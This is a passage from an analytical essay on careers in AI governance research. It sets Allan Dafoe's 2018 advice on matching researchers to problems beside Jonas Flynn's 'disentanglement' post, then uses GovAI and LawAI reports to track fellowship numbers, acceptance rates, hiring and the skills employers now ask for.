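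Wiblin raised the same idea with Dafoe about six weeks later. Dafoe agreed that disentanglement seemed the highest priority for research, though he said it was hard to do at scale. He disagreed with Flynn about what everyone else could do. He told Wiblin and Harris that there was already "normal science to be done", using the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for routine research within an accepted framework, and that researchers in diplomatic history, public choice or international relations could start on well-defined projects at once. He also encouraged anyone who thought they might be good at disentanglement to try it.

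An endnote to Flynn's post describes much the same disagreement among his reviewers, without naming them. They differed over how many well-defined questions were left and how much the answers would help anyone set policy. Dafoe had the stronger case on the first point, because Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy answered a clear question and needed the Chinese expertise that Flynn had asked for. The second point is harder to settle, since a field can produce many sound answers that no government or company uses.

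One reader of the post also argued that waiting does harm, because less careful people will write the policies in the meantime. Another doubted that theory was the bottleneck. This reader wrote that governments and companies are complicated, and that someone with years of experience inside one could refute a clever outsider's hypotheses in minutes. If that is right, the young field should have looked for a few experienced civil servants before looking for another theorist like Bostrom.

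Flynn gave no reason on the page for the label "No longer endorsed". About three years after publication, a reader asked him there to reassess the bottleneck and got no reply on the page. Parts of the post went out of date quickly, such as the job openings with a deadline of 29 September 2017. His claim that policy work was mostly stalled was also about conditions at the time. Either could explain the label, but so could a change of mind about disentanglement itself. The *Disentanglement research* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, still uses his definition.

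### Matching people to problems

In the interview, as in the agenda, Dafoe declined to name a single most important question. He advised newcomers to get a sense of the whole range of research and then look for the part that suits them. He suggested they consider their comparative advantage, interests and background, whether they have an idea that others have neglected, and which community of scholars or policymakers they would be comfortable in. He then advised them to find a project small enough to stand alone, check with others that it would be useful, and report back what they learn.

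Matching researchers to problems that suit them can achieve more than sending everyone to the most important problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that verifying an AI treaty is worth 10 points and understanding public opinion is worth 6. An arms control expert could solve half of the treaty problem. A survey researcher could solve a tenth of it, or half of the public opinion problem. Together they achieve 5 + 1 = 6 points if both work on the treaty, but 5 + 3 = 8 if the survey researcher works on public opinion instead.

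The result depends on the two problems being similarly important. If the treaty were worth 40 points, both people should work on it, since 20 + 4 is more than 20 + 3. Dafoe's advice therefore rests on his view that the field did not yet know which problems were core, and someone who is confident that they do know has less reason to follow it.

Asked what he would look for in a doctoral student, Dafoe named intelligence, which he said comes in different kinds, and drive, whether from passion, conviction or a work ethic. He did not think these distinguished the field from any other. He thought particular skills were unlikely to be the limiting factor because the range of research was so large, and said even people from less useful backgrounds "could retool within a year". Neither he nor Flynn offered evidence beyond experience. If Flynn was right that disentanglement is a separate aptitude,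 a year of hard work would prepare a bright person for Dafoe's normal science but might not help with disentanglement, which both men put first.

Brundage recommended deep expertise in at least one discipline, familiarity with many, and reading about three AI papers a week. The aim was to be able to hold a casual conversation with AI researchers at a conference, not necessarily to do their research. At that pace a newcomer would read about 150 papers in a year, which is demanding but possible alongside a degree.

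Dafoe also thought much of the work could be done in universities, though he admitted that nobody yet knew exactly how. Few professors studied transformative AI, so he advised students to present it as a case of something their discipline already recognised. His examples included dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and industrial policy for leadership in advanced technology. He had found sympathetic professors at Oxford and Yale who would supervise students if they framed the topic well.

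People could also start in a neighbouring field that AI was about to affect, such as cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, or employment and the welfare state. They did not have to move into AI governance later. Dafoe expected AI governance to need specialists in inequality, for instance, who stayed in their own subject and worked closely with the field.

### A doctoral student in international relations

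Suppose a second-year doctoral student has studied arms control, reads archives well and knows little about AI. Flynn would count her among the lucky minority, because international relations is on his list. He would advise her to contact FHI, while Dafoe would advise her on what to work on.

A student whose comparative advantage is in historical cases could use them to test Dafoe's conjecture that states are more likely to cooperate when they can easily verify compliance. She could ask when rival states accept inspection of a dual-use technology, and compare the failure of the Baruch Plan with the success of the arms control efforts behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. For each case, she would record what inspectors needed to see, what other secrets they might learn, and how much a state could gain by cheating before anyone noticed. An arms control specialist could supervise nearly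 all of this, whereas she would have trouble finding a supervisor for a thesis called "Governing superintelligence." In a final chapter, she would ask how far the findings apply to AI, where the same chips and code serve civilian and military purposes.

That final chapter is the weak point, because her department may have nobody who can judge it. *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, by a former software developer who went to study international affairs, describes this problem. Faculty on the programme did not know what backpropagation was, though it is the standard method for training neural networks. The developer wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, and the supervisor insisted on finding someone outside the faculty to help assess it. Dafoe's advice gets her a supervisor, but she should also find a technical reader in her first year.

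Her case is also an easy test, because international relations was Dafoe's own discipline and he knew which framings its scholars would accept. The field also needs expertise in religion, according to the agenda, but a scholar of religion would get much less help from the interview. Dafoe gave no example of a thesis in that subject and named no one who might supervise one.

### Entry through effective altruism

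Much of Dafoe's practical advice directed people to one community. He recommended talks from effective altruism conferences, told people to attend events, and said that getting in was partly a matter of "sending an email to someone", perhaps Flynn. Flynn himself had flown from the United States on four days' notice to work as a temporary office manager at FHI on a three-week contract, hoping to learn the field. He did not present this as a model, and one of his reviewers warned that it could be unhealthy for an institution if highly qualified people took junior operations jobs in the hope of moving straight into research. This route also favours people who can afford the flight and are able to take the risk.

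Critics have worried about what such a community fails to learn. In 2017, a reader of Flynn's post asked why the effort went into helping effective altruists discover AI strategy when experts already existed outside the movement. The reader proposed small teams, each including, among others, a historian, a game theorist, a policy specialist and a deep learning expert, to see whether they agreed on anything. Celia Ford's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in Transformer, makes a related criticism of technical AI safety, whose researchers built their own intellectual community outside the universities and may have lost something valuable as well as escaping academia's problems.

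Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, offers a partial defence in Ford's article, arguing that university computer science is not structured to support research on the scale of the leading companies. Experiments in AI also move faster than a six-year doctorate. This defence is reasonable for technical research but applies much less to governance, where a historian of the Baruch Plan, for example, needs an archive and time.

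The stronger reply for governance is that newcomers in 2017 had few other ways to find out what the field was doing. Brundage pointed out that much of the analysis was unpublished, so people had to talk to those working on it. He also told them to attend conferences in their home discipline and look for collaborators there. Dafoe mentioned meetings held by governments, the OECD and the Partnership on AI. He also called for recruiting political scientists, which shows that he did not want the field to stay inside effective altruism.

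The contacts can also count against people. Ozzie Gooen wrote on the EA Forum that he had heard of several people being turned down for AI policy jobs because of their history in effective altruism. These accounts are second-hand and come without figures on how common the problem is. Gooen was frustrated because the organisations that reject such people may be the ones where their perspective would be most useful. The doctoral student above has some protection, since she can also introduce herself as a specialist in arms control.

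## How did the career advice hold up as GovAI grew?

The interview's career advice depended on several predictions about the field. Dafoe expected a much more substantial research community within two years. He told Wiblin and Harris that leaving a traditional discipline for AI was risky in some ways but "in other ways it's a safe move", because industry, government and philanthropy all wanted expertise. He also thought people might be able to do much of the work inside universities. Wiblin suggested, and Dafoe agreed, that the field would become easier to enter as training improved and that demand for experts would exceed supply. Neither man put a number on the size of these changes, so later evidence can only show whether they were right about the direction and roughly how much changed.

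### A larger research community

The two years ended in November 2019. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre's core team had grown from five researchers to nine by 2020, and it had 21 affiliates and collaborators. It published two major reports and 15 academic papers that year. Flynn had moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, where two more GovAI affiliates, Helen Toner and Remco Zwetsloot, also worked.

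*Fireside Chat*, Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel's conversation from about 2020, gives a rough idea of the size of the wider field. Garfinkel, then a researcher at FHI, thought that at least a few dozen people should be working on the long-term effects of AI, and that the real number was already close to that. Almost nobody was when he started in about 2016. Dafoe was right about the growth, though the field was still small.

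### GovAI without Dafoe

Dafoe left in 2021 to join DeepMind, and Garfinkel later became GovAI's director. GovAI separated from the University of Oxford at about the same time. A charity called Effective Ventures then became its fiscal sponsor, which meant that GovAI operated within the charity's legal and financial structure. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), this arrangement ended in 2024, when GovAI set up its own organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom. Dafoe left the board that year.

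Most of GovAI's growth came after Dafoe left. The table combines figures from that report and from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Seasonal fellows spend three months at GovAI on a supervised project.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Seasonal fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Fellowship applications | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
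| Applications per place | 28 | 269 | 222 |

GovAI says that 36 fellows was a 50% increase, which implies an earlier figure of 24. For 2025, it gives both 81 and 74 fellows, but only 81 fits the 125% increase it reports.

GovAI's spending nearly doubled in 2025, from $6.07 million to $11.9 million, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. Around 2020, Markus Anderljung, then a project manager, hoped for a dozen great researchers in Oxford within a few years. GovAI passed that number, but it moved its UK office to London in April 2025 to be closer to policymakers and a larger pool of talent. It also ran its first fellowship in Washington that October.

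### Did it become easier to get in?

Garfinkel entered the field before the interview, when Dafoe was looking for research assistants and few people were interested. He recalled the process as "fairly non-competitive", and his advice to his past self was to check his email and "get really lucky". Around 2020, GovAI offered ten fellowships a year, and Anderljung guessed that there were fewer than a dozen similar junior posts elsewhere. By 2025, GovAI alone took about eight times as many fellows. It also supported 15 research scholars, who stay for a year, and 16 people completed its part-time online course on AI policy.

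Between 2023 and 2025, places on the fellowship more than tripled, while applications rose 27-fold. The acceptance rate fell from about 3.6% in 2023 to 0.37% in 2024, then rose slightly to 0.45% in 2025. These rates are approximate because people often apply in one year for a place in the next. GovAI closed applications for its summer 2027 research fellowship in November 2026, for example. If all 18,000 applications in 2025 had been for the roughly 100 places that GovAI planned for 2026, the rate would have been 0.56%, still far below the 2023 rate.

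GovAI also reported that applications had grown more than 100-fold in three years. Since there were 9,700 in 2024, there must have been fewer than 100 in 2021. If GovAI still had ten places then, more than one applicant in ten got in. Fellowship applications also surged at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent research organisation, from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The 2025 total apparently includes a new winter programme. The summer programme alone drew 4,971 applications, so like-for-like growth was about eightfold. LawAI does not give the number of places, so its acceptance rate is unknown.

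These figures, which LawAI describes as "demand for this program", measure how many people want to enter the field, whereas Dafoe and Wiblin were talking about how many experts employers want. A rise in applications with few extra places suggests that supply has grown faster than demand, at least for beginners. The totals also overstate supply, because one person may apply to several rounds at both organisations and some applicants have little chance of getting in. The number of qualified people can't have grown 14-fold in one year, as applications did.

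Wiblin's prediction was half right. There are now advertised programmes with deadlines and supervisors, so newcomers no longer have to know whom to email, but promising applicants are much more likely to be turned away.

### Was it a safe move?

Figures on jobs are better evidence of demand. GovAI says about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ends. At that rate, about 22 of the 36 fellows of 2024 would have found such a role. Most of the other former fellows are studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including AI safety.

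This is a good result for a three-month programme, but GovAI chose those fellows from thousands of applicants, and many of the fellows might have found work without it. A fairer test would be to compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. In GovAI's first full survey of alumni, the average respondent thought the programme had brought their career forward by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. But people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, and alumni whose careers went well may have been more likely to reply.

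Former fellows and scholars have gone to three main kinds of employer:

- **Government:** the UK's AI Security Institute and its technology department, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and the US Senate
- **Think tanks and nonprofits:** RAND, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Foundation for American Innovation and LawAI
- **Industry:** Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body

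Some of the earliest entrants have done very well. Jade Leung, who shared project management at GovAI in 2018, went on to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Wiblin interviewed Dafoe again for 80,000 Hours in February 2025 and said that people who "got in on the ground floor" had flourished. Dafoe agreed and urged newcomers to "hop trains as soon as they can". But both men were thinking of people they still knew of, and those who tried the field in 2018 and left are harder to count.

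The field is still hiring. GovAI planned to enlarge its research team by 25–50% in 2026, and LawAI, which grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025, expected to grow by another 50%. But the two organisations together added only about 18 posts in 2025, while their fellowships drew about 24,000 applications. Governments and companies also hire, but nobody has published a count of vacancies across the field.

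Experts can be in short supply even when there are many applicants, because an institution may be unable to afford the people it needs. LawAI puts the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at roughly $10 million, about a twentieth of the pay that Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher. GovAI considers expertise and staffing in government bodies "uncomfortably scarce". Both organisations raise money to train people for such jobs, so they have an interest in stressing the shortage, but the budget figure supports their view.

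The jobs are not especially secure. GovAI's summer 2026 advertisement for research fellows, reposted on the funding site Fundit as *GOVAI Research Fellows*, offers renewable two-year contracts. In its report for 2024, GovAI said it wanted to rely less on a relatively small number of donors. FHI, where many of the first researchers started, closed that year.

Dafoe's claim has held up fairly well for the people it was about, those trained in a traditional discipline. An economist or arms control specialist who fails to find a post in AI governance can still work in their original field. A recent graduate whose only speciality is AI governance has no such fallback, and now faces far more competition than in 2018.

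### Room in universities

Dafoe's centre grew mostly after it left its university, but individual academics have fared better within universities. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote GovAI's 2018 study of China's AI strategy, teaches political science at George Washington University and has published a book on how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers. Dafoe had recommended much the same framing to students. Robert Trager, a visiting researcher at GovAI in 2020, directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

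Law schools also have faculty who work on AI governance. LawAI's affiliates include professors at Fordham, Alabama and Denver, and its director, Christoph Winter, is also an assistant professor of law and AI at Cambridge. Holding both posts is one way to combine university research with advising governments, which a separate organisation may be better suited to do.

So Dafoe was right that academic careers in the field were possible. These examples do not show how likely such careers were, because they leave out students who failed to find a supervisor or a permanent post.

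### What employers ask for now

The 2018 lists named mostly academic fields, while current guides put more weight on what a candidate has already done. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* calls research experience the most important qualification for research work. It also recommends working in government, at a think tank or on a campaign, and having deep knowledge of AI or of a subject such as administrative law, economic policy or biosecurity. In its 2026 advertisement, GovAI welcomes applicants from many backgrounds but requires them to have shown that they can produce research that matters to AI governance. People may still be able to retrain within a year, as Dafoe thought, but an employer with thousands of applicants can choose those who have already done so.

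The biggest change is in law, which Dafoe's lists left out. The EU's AI Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, and companies now need to know what it requires of them. GovAI expected much of its 2026 risk management work to concern new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. Two former LawAI scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and three more alumni were due to follow in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* recommends law degrees as well as policy master's degrees for work in Washington. Flynn and Brundage were right to recommend law in 2017, though neither could have known about this legislation.

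Technical skill has become a speciality within governance. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* lists a quantitative background, especially in computer science or machine learning, as the main requirement, but says that explaining technical ideas clearly often matters more than being at the frontier of research. This is a shift of emphasis from Dafoe's advice, which had already listed AI among the fields useful for studying the technical landscape.

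A report by Luca Righetti of GovAI, summarised in GovAI's annual report, is an example of the newer work. Companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but governments cannot tell from a test score how much danger to expect. Righetti supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. Using historical cases, expert judgements and forecasting methods, he estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimated 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reached similar median estimates, but all were highly uncertain. The project needed biosecurity, which was not on Dafoe's list, as well as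 the forecasting he had included.

Experimenters also have more to do than in 2018, because they can now study AI systems that people use at work. Sam Manning of GovAI and several legal scholars ran a randomised trial of AI tools on legal tasks and found productivity gains of 34–140% on most of the tasks. Such trials give researchers who prefer experiments a way into the field, though studying AI that does not yet exist remains a problem.

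Experience of policymaking has gained value too. GovAI sends some of its scholars to work temporarily in the UK government and at the OECD.

Dafoe's lists also left out the people who run organisations. GovAI describes the demand for staff in operations, communications and management as urgent. In 2026 it started a fellowship for such people to work on projects outside traditional research. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the AI Security Institute and the safety organisation FAR.AI were among those that proposed projects in the first summer.

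People in AI governance still come from a wide range of backgrounds, including political science, which is now one of many more disciplines in the field. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank comparable to GovAI, includes an Air Force veteran with a law degree and a bioengineer who once led a research project's computational unit. GovAI's Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy before doing a doctorate in international relations, and Valerie Belu, who runs its training programmes, has a doctorate in politics.

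### How Dafoe's own account changed

In the 2018 interview, Dafoe complained that building a community left too little time for research. Two years later, he argued in the essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* that most of the value of research came from building the field.

He contrasted two ways of valuing research. Under the "product model", a project's value lies in its written answer, as with vaccine research. Under the "field building model", its value also comes from training researchers, bringing in new expertise, giving thoughtful people authority and helping place them in good jobs. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from these other benefits. He thought the written product made up a larger share of the value in AI safety, though still less than half.

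Dafoe's main example was international control of AI. He predicted that any detailed plan written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, because too much would depend on details nobody could foresee. The fate of the Baruch Plan had depended on the bargaining between Washington and Moscow, the technical details of making a bomb, and the personalities of a few officials. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped others see the danger early, but he could not have written a treaty to control them. Dafoe concluded that the field should prepare experts who could adapt their knowledge when the time came and who had the trust of those in power.

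This partly answers the worry that researchers might produce sound work nobody uses. A student who writes a thesis on nuclear inspections may later advise a minister on AI, even if the minister never reads the thesis. But Dafoe gave no calculation for the 80%, and the estimate favoured the kind of centre he was running. It is also hard to tell when a research programme has failed if a paper's main value lies in its by-products. Dafoe limited this problem by advising researchers to aim for good written work anyway, since that is how they gain expertise and credibility. He also noted that written answers matter more once a problem is urgent and well defined, which was closer to the situation in 2025, when Anderljung was helping to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

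The essay also gave reasons to recruit more widely. Dafoe argued that people worried about superintelligence should also consider a world of many specialised AI systems, and one in which AI changes society gradually, as electricity did. The more weight someone gives these other scenarios, the more kinds of expertise they will think the field needs. He wanted the field to be a "Metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, "rather than an isolated Island", and his Oxford Handbook chapter kept this broad view.

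Dafoe's own career then followed the essay's advice about access. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had been informally advising DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and believed he could do more from inside the company. He had concluded from history that at critical moments much depends on the ideas and character of the few people making the decisions. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, where his team tests models for dangerous capabilities and advises on policy.

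A drawback of working inside a company is that one can no longer judge it as an outsider. This showed in the same interview, when Wiblin told Dafoe that AI companies said they wanted binding rules but had not lobbied for any law that would really constrain them. Dafoe said he was "speaking for Google" and pointed to its voluntary commitments and its part in the talks on the EU code. He may well have been right about how seriously Google took them.

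Dafoe had changed his mind very little about who the field needs. He called social science "a huge gap" and asked for more political scientists, economists, historians, philosophers, sociologists and ethnographers. His team was looking for specialists in domestic and international politics, the governance of technology, and forecasting, all of which were in the 2018 agenda. His call for sociologists and ethnographers is more surprising, because in the same interview he described sociology and ethnography as the tools of the constructivists he had disagreed with at Cornell.
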